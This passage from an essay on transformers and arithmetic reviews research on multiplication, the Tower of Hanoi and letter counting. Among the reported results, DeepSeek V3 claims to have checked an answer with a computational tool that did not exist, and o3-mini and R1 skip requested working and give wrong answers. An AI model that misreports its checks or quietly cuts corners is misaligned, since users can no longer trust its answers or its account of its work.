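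The error rate can also be extremely low on familiar lengths. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to multiply nine-digit numbers with the working written out, which takes about 265 tokens. The model's accuracy rounded to 100%. If at least 99.5% of its answers were right, the chance of a fatal mistake was below one in 50,000 per token. At that rate, a model has an even chance of getting through more than 36,000 tokens without one. LeCun is right that e isn't zero, but the formula alone doesn't show whether a fatal mistake becomes likely after dozens of tokens or tens of thousands.

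LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). If errors cluster in hard problems, a model gets more answers right than the formula predicts. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps overall, and each problem takes 81 steps. If the errors are independent, it gets 44% of problems right. If half the problems are free of errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, it gets 60% right. Clustering slows the decline in accuracy as problems get longer, but doesn't stop it unless some problems really are free of errors. Bie and colleagues later found, however, that errors in carrying were roughly independent.

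The premise that matters most is that mistakes are permanent. The bound c / (c + ε) is very sensitive to it. With ε at 1%:

| Chance of getting back on track at each step | Highest accuracy on a very long chain |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |

Dziri and colleagues assumed that a model recovers from an error only by accident. Recovery would not be accidental in a model that rereads and corrects its working, or in one attached to a program that rejects bad steps. Miranda proposes fitting a mathematical model with a fixed chance of recovery at each step, to see whether it matches real systems better than LeCun's formula does.

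In 2023 the pessimistic assumption was reasonable for multiplication. A model giving a direct answer can't go back and change a digit, and the worked solutions used to fine-tune GPT-3 went straight from question to answer, so they gave it no examples of catching a mistake. Reasoning models, which learn to check their own working, came later. Even so, the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* describes even o1 as unreliable at multiplying large numbers.

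A simpler problem with using this argument against transformers is that it isn't specific to them. Dziri and colleagues note that their results apply to any system that performs the steps well but imperfectly. That includes a person multiplying by hand, who will also get most long products wrong if they slip on one step in a hundred and never check. We normally tell such a person to check their work rather than conclude that people have a built-in limit on multiplication.

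### Writing the answer backwards

Several groups found that changing how transformers are trained greatly affects how well they do arithmetic. If transformers had a built-in limit on arithmetic, such changes should have little effect.

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a six-layer network with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on three-digit addition. With 10,000 ordinary examples, it got about 87% of new sums right. They then reversed the digits of the answers, so that 128 + 367 = 495 became 128 + 367 = 594, and the same network reached nearly 100% with only a few thousand examples.

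A network that writes the answer from right to left no longer has to work out the carries in advance. At each position, it needs only the two digits above and the carry. Writing out the steps helped further, and with the most detailed steps the network needed only about 1,000 examples.

The usual order may also lead a network to learn the wrong method. During training, the network is given the correct earlier digits when it predicts each new one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the possibility that the leading digits of a sum reveal something about the later ones, so the network learns to rely on them instead of adding.

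Lee and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the claim about matching fragments. They removed 500 randomly chosen numbers from the training data. The network trained on reversed answers still got 100% of the sums involving those numbers right, so it wasn't looking up whole problems. They then removed the digit 5 from the units place only, and accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%. A child who knows that 5 + 3 is 8 in the tens column knows it in the units column too. The network only partly applied what it had learned in other columns to the units column, which puts it somewhere between a memorised table and a general rule.

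A network trained on reversed answers may not learn the school method. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers adding four numbers learn the high digits before the low ones, even when they write the low ones first.

### Telling the network which column a digit is in

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that transformers have more trouble lining up the digits of long numbers than adding them. People write the numbers in columns, but a transformer receives them as one long string and must match, for example, the fourth digit of one number with the fourth digit of the other, many tokens away.

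A transformer normally receives a signal marking each token's position in the text. The researchers added a second signal marking each digit's position within its own number. With the numbers written backwards, every units digit gets marker 1, every tens digit marker 2, and so on. Training on twenty-digit numbers this way would never use marker 80, so during training the researchers started the count at a random point between 1 and 100. This trained the network on high markers using short numbers.

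Researchers trained a network on additions of up to twenty digits, for one day on a single graphics card. On longer problems, with up to 100 digits, its accuracy averaged 92.9%. A version that ran the same layers more than once reached 99.1%. Networks could add numbers six times as long as any in training, up from a previous record of two and a half times. The fix was a better label on each digit, so Nogueira and colleagues, whose T5 models had failed at a much smaller increase in length, were right that scale was not the answer.

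McLeish and colleagues used the same markers to train a network on products of up to fifteen digits by fifteen. It became nearly perfect at writing the answers without intermediate steps, at sizes where GPT-4 scored zero. This shows that a transformer can multiply fifteen-digit numbers directly. They did not train the network on any ordinary text, so the result leaves open whether a general-purpose model would keep this skill alongside everything else it learns.

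### Taking the working away

Written-out steps give a model somewhere to store intermediate results, and during training they also show it how to get from the question to the answer. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the training benefit without the storage.

They first trained a teacher model to multiply by writing out each step. A second model learned to produce the answer from the teacher's internal activity, and a third learned to predict that activity from the question alone. Together, the second and third models could answer without writing out the steps. On five-digit products, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, reached 96% accuracy, up from 2% with ordinary training. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, reached only 10%. A plausible explanation was that it had too few layers.

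That turned out to be wrong. The 2024 method from Deng, Choi and Shieber is much simpler. It starts with a model that writes out all its working, then deletes the working a few tokens at a time from the beginning, and trains the model a little more after each cut. For 12 × 34, the training text starts as the question, then 48 + 360, then 408 (with all the digits reversed). By the end only the question and the answer are left. This is what it did for the 12-layer GPT-2 Small:

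| Digits | Ordinary training, direct answer | Working gradually removed, direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 × 9 | 0% | 99% |

GPT-2, which couldn't add three and five in 2019, could now multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit products, and the model has only 12 layers, but a single layer can compute many of the products in parallel.

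The method is sensitive to small changes in training. Training collapsed when 16 tokens of working were removed per pass through the data instead of 8. Of two runs that differed only in their random starting point, one learned nine-digit multiplication and the other failed. At eleven digits, the model still needed some of its working.

### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

The same network can succeed or fail at multiplication depending on how it is trained. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of networks that succeeded and networks that failed, to find out what the failing ones lacked.

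A tiny two-layer transformer was trained from scratch on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit products, about one in a thousand of the 81 million possible. With ordinary training, it got about 1% of new problems right, and a 12-layer network did no better. When the training examples included intermediate working that was gradually removed, the two-layer network got 100% right.

Both kinds of network wrote the answer from right to left. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them a<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub> and so on in one number and b<sub>0</sub>, b<sub>1</sub> and so on in the other. To find digit k of the answer, add up every product a<sub>i</sub> × b<sub>j</sub> for which i + j = k, then add the carry from the previous position. Bai and colleagues call the result the running sum. Its last digit goes into the answer and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34:

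| Position | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on four single-digit products, plus a carry that depends on six earlier ones. This digit, in the middle of the answer, therefore depends on every digit of both numbers.

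Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and recorded which digits of the answer were affected. In the successful network, each change affected the answer digits that depend on the changed digit. In the failed network, some changes had no effect on the middle digits of the answer, even though those digits depend on the ones changed. They also tried to recover the running sum from each network's internal activity with a simple linear formula, which worked far better on the successful network.

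The researchers could also trace the network's method. In the first layer, each attention head (a component that fetches information from other tokens) takes one digit from each number and stores something equivalent to their product. The second layer collects the stored products that belong to the next digit of the answer. Two layers are enough because the network can store intermediate results at the tokens of the question and retrieve them later.

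The failed network learned the last two digits and the first one almost at once, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. Dziri and colleagues had found roughly the same digits easy and hard for GPT-4. By this stage the middle digits were the only remaining source of error, so training was directed entirely at them, yet the network still did not get better at them. It was stuck at a point where no small adjustment improved its answers.

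Bai and colleagues then tested their explanation by adding one thing to ordinary training. While the network wrote each digit, two of its attention heads also had to predict the running sum, and training penalised them for getting it wrong:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for wrong tokens + λ × average squared error in the running sums

The constant λ sets how much the extra task counts. The network was never given written-out steps. With the same two layers and the same examples, it got 99% of new problems right.

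Two layers can hold a working method for four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training failed to find it, so the network's design was not the obstacle. The claim of a built-in limit conflated what a network can represent with what ordinary training finds. Feng and colleagues had already proved that suitable settings exist. Here, researchers found such settings and showed what kind of hint leads training to them.

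A critic could fairly object that the hint supplies most of the method, since whoever provides the running sums must already know how to multiply. Bai and colleagues agree that their fix is specific to this task. They hope for a general method that would help with similar problems, but they don't have one.

Ordinary training can also teach models long multiplication, though it seems very inefficient and its results depend heavily on the examples used. With ten times as many examples and models that had already trained on ordinary text, Deng and colleagues got between 29% and 76% on four-digit products. They also mention a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%, and a version of GPT-2 Small that learned products of up to fourteen digits from a mixture of short and long problems, with no working.

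### Products longer than any in training

None of this contradicts the main finding in *Faith and Fate*, which was about problems larger than those in training. Bai and colleagues tested only four-digit multiplication. Deng and colleagues always tested on problems of the same length as those in training. Lee and colleagues found that a network trained on sums of every length but one struggled with the missing length. McLeish and colleagues got models to add numbers much longer than those in training, but their near-perfect results in multiplication were all within the training range of up to fifteen digits.

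Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, blames the way researchers present the problem. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring figures. The distant connections that Bai and colleagues describe appear when the two numbers are written as a single line of text. Wei instead laid out binary numbers on a grid, with each cell holding the product of one digit from each number. A network with 321 parameters was then trained to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. Repeating this update moves the products into the right columns and passes the carries along. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, the network made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits, about 683 times as long as the longest in training.

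This shows that the rule for multiplication is simple and that a neural network can learn it exactly. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the grid comes with all the single-digit products filled in, and training gave the network the correct next state of the grid at every step. Transformers given the same grid and the same training also learned to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when Wei ran them step after step on larger grids. Wei suspects the cause is the attention mechanism, which spreads its weight over the whole input and so behaves differently when the input is larger.

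According to Wei, the best earlier attempts to get transformers to multiply numbers longer than those they were trained on had reached two or three times that length. This limit hardly matters to a company that wants its model to multiply, because a computer can generate correct products of any length to train on. It matters more to the argument about understanding, because a child who has properly learned to multiply four-digit numbers can multiply forty-digit ones, given enough time, and these networks could not.

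## Reasoning models and tools: how far the digit limit moved

Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who had helped train GPT-2 to multiply nine-digit numbers, tested OpenAI's commercial models on multiplication in autumn 2024. GPT-4o had trouble even with four-digit numbers, while OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1, had trouble beyond about nine digits. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Deng called this a notable improvement but "still a major flaw". A language model trained to multiply numbers of up to nine digits typically can't go on to ten, as a high-school student easily can.

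That is true of the small networks described above, because the researchers chose the training problems. It is harder to apply to o1 because, as Deng acknowledged, OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed its training data. Nobody outside the company can say whether ten-digit products were new to o1 or it had been trained on them and still made mistakes.

### Four digits, nine, thirteen

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3-mini in January 2025, and by February people were arguing about its failures past 13 digits. The work of multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, so the rise in the digit limit was a bigger change than it sounds. The last column below gives the error rate at which a model would have an even chance of getting the whole product right, if its errors were independent.

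| Model | Trouble starts at about | Single-digit products needed | Error rate for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 digits | 16 | 4.2% |
| o1 | 9 digits | 81 | 0.9% |
| o3-mini | 13 digits | 169 | 0.4% |

By this rough estimate, errors per step fell about tenfold in less than a year. It is rough partly because "trouble" need not mean a 50% failure rate, and partly because the error rate per step isn't constant. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025), a blog post by a philosophy teacher, gives some of Deng's results for o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. The model got 69.2% of six-digit by eight-digit products right, which implies an error rate of about 0.8% for each of the 48 single-digit products. At that rate it should have missed about one in nine products of two four-digit numbers, but it got them all right. Like GPT-4, o1-mini made more errors per step when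 the numbers were longer.

The blog post also points out that nobody asks a nine-year-old to multiply a six-digit number by an eight-digit one. A child who multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly passes the exam, and most adults would make mistakes or lose patience well before thirteen digits.

### The nine-digit product in 2025 and 2026

For models newer than o3-mini, one of the few running records is an informal web page, *LLM Mental Math* (2025). Its test consists of seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models got six right, and no model got the nine-digit one. The output from DeepSeek's V3 included a claim to have checked a result with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist. In June 2026, with five attempts at each multiplication, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 all scored 35 out of 35. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored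 34, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 10.

The 2025 result for the nine-digit product is unreliable because the answer key was wrong. The test's author calculated the key in JavaScript, whose ordinary numbers are exact only up to about 16 digits, and this product has 18. The right answer is 121,932,631,112,635,269, which JavaScript rounds to a number ending in 260, so the test may have marked correct answers as wrong. The author fixed the key in 2026 but did not rerun the older models.

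The 2026 scores are based on very few problems. A model that gets a nine-digit product right only 55% of the time will get five out of five in about one run in twenty. The numbers also have consecutive digits, as people tend to write them in examples, so some of the answers may well be in the training text. Still, five out of five is much better than GPT-4 did. It got none of its nine-digit products right, even when it wrote out the steps.

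Larger tests from 2026 mostly covered weaker models or shorter numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) used 16,991 multiplications, but it tested direct answers and went no further than three-digit by four-digit problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested numbers of up to fifteen digits, giving models 50 problems at each length and telling them to work step by step. The best of the seven models got more than half of the eight-digit products right, and all seven failed at fifteen digits.

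Patil and colleagues counted any answer within 0.5% of the true product as correct, which makes the failure at fifteen digits more surprising. A model could have passed by multiplying the first four digits of each number and adding the right number of zeros. But the newest of the seven models dated from spring 2025, and none was an OpenAI reasoning model, so this test is weak evidence about the models that scored 35 out of 35.

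Patil and colleagues also revived the idea of a built-in limit. They had the models add up many small products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven models were perfect with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 235 billion. The researchers attributed this to a hard constraint of the transformer, which they argued cannot hold so many intermediate results at once. That explanation seems strange because the models were writing out their steps. A model that keeps a running total needs only one number at a time, which it can read from its own output. The seven models also shared a prompt and a test procedure, either of which could produce a common threshold.

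### Unable or unwilling?

The argument about o3-mini took place partly in the comments under a newsletter post on the forum LessWrong, *If we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win*. One side argued that a system that has read all of human literature but still can't extend multiplication past 13 digits "has no understanding of what a multiplication algorithm is". The newsletter questioned this argument: "Have you met a human trying to reliably multiply numbers?"

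One user asked o3-mini, on its high-effort setting, to explain a basic multiplication algorithm and then apply it to 13-digit numbers. The model wrote that carrying out all the steps would take a long time, skipped them and gave a wrong answer. The user then told it to follow the algorithm however long it took, and its answer was correct.

A single correct 25-digit answer can't plausibly be luck, so it refutes the claim that o3-mini couldn't carry out the algorithm at this length, though it doesn't show how often it could. The user still criticized the model, arguing that if it relied on its shortcut to give the exact answer, it had misjudged its own mental arithmetic, whereas a person who understands multiplication knows when they are only estimating.

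Another user had seen the same thing with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which rejected the manual method as too slow and searched for a hidden pattern in the numbers. That user blamed the training, because reasoning models are trained on clever puzzles where working through the calculation is usually the wrong approach. This fits the description of o3-mini in *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) as a "vibes-based solver" that has a great deal of knowledge but lacks precision.

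The full working need not be very long. The compact layout that Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 took about 265 tokens for nine digits, and the same layout would take around 550 for thirteen. GPT-4 used a wordier layout in a transcript that Bob published in 2023. It split 423 × 567 into nine partial products and then added them one at a time, copying out all the remaining ones on each line, for a total of 45 numbers. Doing the same for thirteen digits would mean copying out more than 14,000 numbers, many of them over a dozen digits long. A model's tendency to avoid writing out the full working may therefore be reasonable given the way it usually writes, even though a much shorter layout exists.

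To separate inability from unwillingness, a tester could repeatedly give a model the same long multiplication problems with and without an instruction to write every step. If accuracy jumps with the instruction, the model had an ability it wasn't using. If the model writes every step and still gets the answer wrong, the tester can look for the first wrong step. The tester could also ask for the work in short pieces, so that no reply is long enough to deter the model.

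*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* argues that a model's written steps are just more output and may not reflect what goes on inside the network. With a child, a teacher can usually assume that the written work shows how the child got the answer. The objection matters less for long products, because a model that can't multiply thirteen-digit numbers directly has to get the answer from the steps.

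### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, including several of the researchers who had changed the names and numbers in GSM8K, made much the same argument with four puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi got the most attention. It starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

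There is a simple recipe. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the work and adds one move:

moves(n) = 2 × moves(n − 1) + 1 = 2<sup>n</sup> − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move meant failure. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts at each size and usually allowed the models up to 64,000 tokens.

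Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to about zero. Putting the recipe in the prompt made hardly any difference. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more working, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

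The paper drew a lot of press. Gary Marcus's column on it in *The Guardian* was headlined "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the paper was a more thorough version of the trick questions people had long used to expose weaknesses in language models.

The best-known reply came from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the models had run into output length limits. An early version calculated that the largest solvable puzzle had six or seven disks, because it assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks, and eight disks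 need only about 2,600. Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse came well before the limit, but maintained that the models were choosing to stop. In someone else's rerun of the test, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. If the model had only cut its list short, there would be no reason for the moves it did list to be illegal. They also reran R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, to test whether unlucky choices over a long list caused the failures. It collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before.

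The early mistakes are also hard to explain by a constant error rate per move. If a model went wrong once in every 40 moves, it would solve the 31-move, five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude solved it nearly every time. Something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable, just as longer numbers did for each step of a multiplication.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the last one had left the disks. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on, mostly moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also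 retested the puzzle and reports that the token limit was not the main constraint.

So unwillingness to write a long answer doesn't explain the Hanoi results, at least for Gemini. Solving the puzzle in short pieces does add one difficulty, because the model has to work out its place in the procedure from the position of the disks. But someone who understands the puzzle well should be able to do that.

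Lawsen's other complaint was about a puzzle called River Crossing, and the critics were plainly right about it. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included these unsolvable cases and scored the models as failing them. They dropped the cases in the revised version but said their main finding stood because the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

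That defence did not hold up well for newer models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It had little trouble with the two-person boat, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. With a four-person boat it reliably got 100 pairs across, which takes about 200 crossings. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work. A model that can write about 200 correct crossings but not 255 correct Hanoi moves has a weakness that depends on the puzzle, not a general inability to follow a long procedure.

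Dalton (2025), in *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic*, found the same pattern in multiplication. Dalton had Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiply longer and longer numbers, with various limits on how many tokens it could write before answering. Accuracy dropped abruptly at a certain length, and past some point Claude wrote less as the numbers grew longer. A higher limit moved the drop to longer numbers, even though Claude never reached the limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens it wrote at most about 3,000, and with a limit of 8,192 it did better while still writing fewer than 4,096.

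Dalton concluded that the model relies on rules of thumb that fail on long numbers. That may be so, but a fixed inability would not shift when a setting gives the model more room, especially room it doesn't use. It seems more likely that part of the digit limit came from how Claude had learned to ration its effort.

### Giving the model a program to run

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Such a program needs only a few lines. Lawsen reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give exact figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore write down a rule that works for any number of disks, even though it could not reliably follow that rule for eight disks.

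Researchers had been using this division of labour for years. In program-aided prompting, the solved examples in the prompt are short programs instead of worked solutions. For the kennel problem in GSM8K, a model would write something like (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 in Python, which would return 147. Like the calculator GPT-3 had on the same test, this prevents arithmetic errors but not mistakes in setting up the calculation.

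Setting up the calculation was the weak point on harder problems too. In August 2023 Ernest Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 original science and math problems at high-school and college level, using two plug-ins, the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter, which runs programs. The plug-ins helped considerably, but GPT-4 often had trouble putting a problem into a form they could answer. A year later Davis gave the same problems to an early version of o1 (*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, 2024). It did much better, though still far from perfectly, and its failures were often on problems that required spatial reasoning.

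Users no longer have to install plug-ins. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could run code or search the web on its own while reasoning, and the newsletter post *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* recommended it for jobs that depend on tools. Such a system can now give users an exact thirteen-digit product if it runs the code and copies the result correctly. Gemini did not always do both with long additions in 2026.

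Sceptics reply that people already had calculators, so getting the right answer with one defeats the purpose of the test. Normcore Tech's *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (2024) explains that people set these models sums to find out whether they can reason. Shojaee and colleagues compare tool use to a student who complains about integrating by hand when software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. They also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese gives sensible replies in it by following a rulebook. Marcus, in *Math is hard*, writes that his work will be done when the field learns how to get "algebraic abstractions from data, reliably", which a call to Python does not do.

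This is a fair answer to anyone who treats a correct product from Python as proof that the model understands multiplication. It doesn't support the argument that progress will stall, because that argument is about what systems will be able to do, and a system with a calculator can multiply. A reader of Marcus's essay made a similar point, that early PCs used a separate maths chip for harder arithmetic and hardly anyone thought less of them for it.

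Shojaee and colleagues also ask how anyone can expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps. Lawsen's experiment suggests that a model can write a procedure that it can't execute reliably. Carrying out a procedure hundreds of times takes much longer than stating it once, and any mistake makes the result wrong. Human programmers would also do poorly if they had to execute their own programs by hand.

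A tool can also help without doing the sum. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave small networks an external memory that they could read and write a little at a time, much as a person uses squared paper. The networks, which used the Mamba and LSTM designs rather than the transformer, still had to work out each digit themselves. After training on worked examples with five-digit numbers, they added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Deng had found this kind of extension to unfamiliar lengths missing, although the training examples here spelled out the procedure step by step.

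Lawsen's programs are weaker evidence of understanding than they look, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web and a model may have memorized one. Shojaee and colleagues raise this objection, but grant that tools would become valuable on problems with no known program, where the model has to work one out by reasoning.

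## Counting letters and comparing decimals, 2022–2026

Few people can check a thirteen-digit product in their heads, but anyone can see that "strawberry" has three r's and that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. When language models got these questions wrong, people shared the mistakes much more widely than any table of multiplication scores. Often nobody recorded which model had answered or whether it had written out any working first.

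### A forecast about counting words

In August 2022, seven months before GPT-4 came out, the LessWrong thread *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* (2022) collected predictions. One participant thought it more than 60% likely that GPT-4 would be unable to reliably count how often a given word occurs in a sentence, "except possibly for single digit numbers". The participant had tried this only on the German company Aleph Alpha's largest model, which couldn't do it at all. The participant considered the task unimpressive because their daughter could probably count ten things at age two.

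The forecast is hard to score. It didn't specify how often GPT-4 had to be right or whether the model could number the words as it went. Like the multiplication forecasts, it also didn't specify a prompt. It covered only counts of ten or more, and a word almost never appears ten times in an ordinary sentence. It is much easier to check another participant's prediction that GPT-4 would be unable to tell whether any string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s "without resorting to chain-of-thought".

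The closest later evidence suggests the forecaster was probably right about direct answers. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models, released one to two years after GPT-4, how many items were in a list of 3 to 15. On lists of common words, their accuracy ranged from 30% to 89%. One version of Alibaba's Qwen model counted ten items correctly every time but eleven items only 5% of the time, because it tended to give a nearby even number. Counting the items in a list is probably easier than counting one word in a sentence, since the model doesn't have to pick out the right word first.

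Tokenization doesn't easily explain these errors. When Ait Hou and colleagues replaced the words with random strings, each item took about four times as many tokens, yet all seven models did better. The strings were more distinctive than common words, so this doesn't rule out every problem with the input. Even when a model answered incorrectly, a simple formula could usually recover the true count from its internal activity. The formula worked only for list lengths within the range used to fit it, so the model may have had a rough gauge of length instead of a general ability to count.

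Other forecasts in the 2022 thread were about letters. One participant was 65% confident that GPT-4 would be unable to reverse short strings of English text. After GPT-4's release, another returned to report that it had tried to make a word from the letters of "Croatia" and produced "carotid", although "Croatia" has no d.

### Two r's in "strawberry"

The best-known letter question of 2024 was how many times r occurs in "strawberry". Most language models answered two, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024).

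People drew very different conclusions from this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it as an example of "jagged intelligence", his term for the way models do some hard things well and some easy things badly. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) compared language models to Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who remembers every detail of his life but, the narrator suspects, is not very capable of thought. On this view, the miscount shows that a model has stored a great deal of information without being able to reason about it.

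In Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), the linguist Mark Liberman described ChatGPT badly miscounting the e's in a sentence from the Declaration of Independence. He called the error a puzzle and warned people not to rely on ChatGPT for even the simplest data analysis. A reader replied that it was hardly a puzzle, since somebody explained it every time such an example went viral.

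The usual explanation is that tokens hide the letters. GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The network's input for "berry" doesn't directly mark its two r's, so the network has to learn the spelling from its training text, and it has to do this separately for other tokens. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, point out that GPT-4's vocabulary contains eleven versions of "apple", which differ in features such as capital letters and leading spaces.

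If this explanation is right, a miscount is a bit like a person failing to say how many r's are in a word they have only heard, and would be weak evidence about reasoning. Several groups have tested the explanation, with mixed results.

### Do tokens explain the miscounts?

Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o did best, with errors in 17% of words. Most of the models made errors in more than half.

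The models rarely reported letters that weren't in the word, and they were usually right about letters that occurred once. Most mistakes involved repeated letters, which the models tended to undercount. How common a word was on the web made almost no difference.

Fu and colleagues then looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Sometimes both are in one token, like the r's in "berry", and sometimes they are in two. Error rates were similar in both cases. Fu and colleagues argued that, since the models could recognise a single letter inside a token, their trouble with letters in two tokens must come from adding them up. They concluded that tokenisation was not the main problem.

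But a model could produce much the same results by reporting "one" for every letter it detects. Most letters in a word occur only once, so this method would usually be right for single letters and always wrong for double ones, however the tokeniser cut the word. Fu and colleagues raise a similar possibility. So their comparison doesn't show that the models had information about how many r's each token contained.

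Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the token explanation more directly by giving models each letter of a word as a separate token. Accuracy stayed about the same or got worse. The models could still judge whether a film review was favourable when it was split into letters, with only a small loss of accuracy, which suggests that the unfamiliar format alone does not explain the result.

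Xu and Ma took this as a refutation of the token explanation. It shows that revealing the letters isn't enough. But models may have trouble both seeing the letters and counting them within a single run of the network, in which case fixing the first problem wouldn't help much while the second remained.

Rabe and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the same text in the same order. Each had roughly 800 million parameters, not counting the lists of numbers that represent tokens. In one model, they mixed information about each token's spelling into its list.

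| Task | Ordinary tokens | Tokens with spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy at counting more than doubled, which is good evidence that tokens make letter counting harder to learn. On "strawberry", the ordinary model answered two and the altered one answered three. But the altered model still got nearly three-quarters of the counting problems wrong. It also never reversed a word correctly and usually repeated it forwards. Both models were tiny by commercial standards, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to larger ones.

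Some networks may also hold information about the count that doesn't reach the answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on words where the right count was one, two or three equally often. The models had to answer directly and scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Versions of Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered "1", which fits the simple habit that could explain Fu and colleagues' results.

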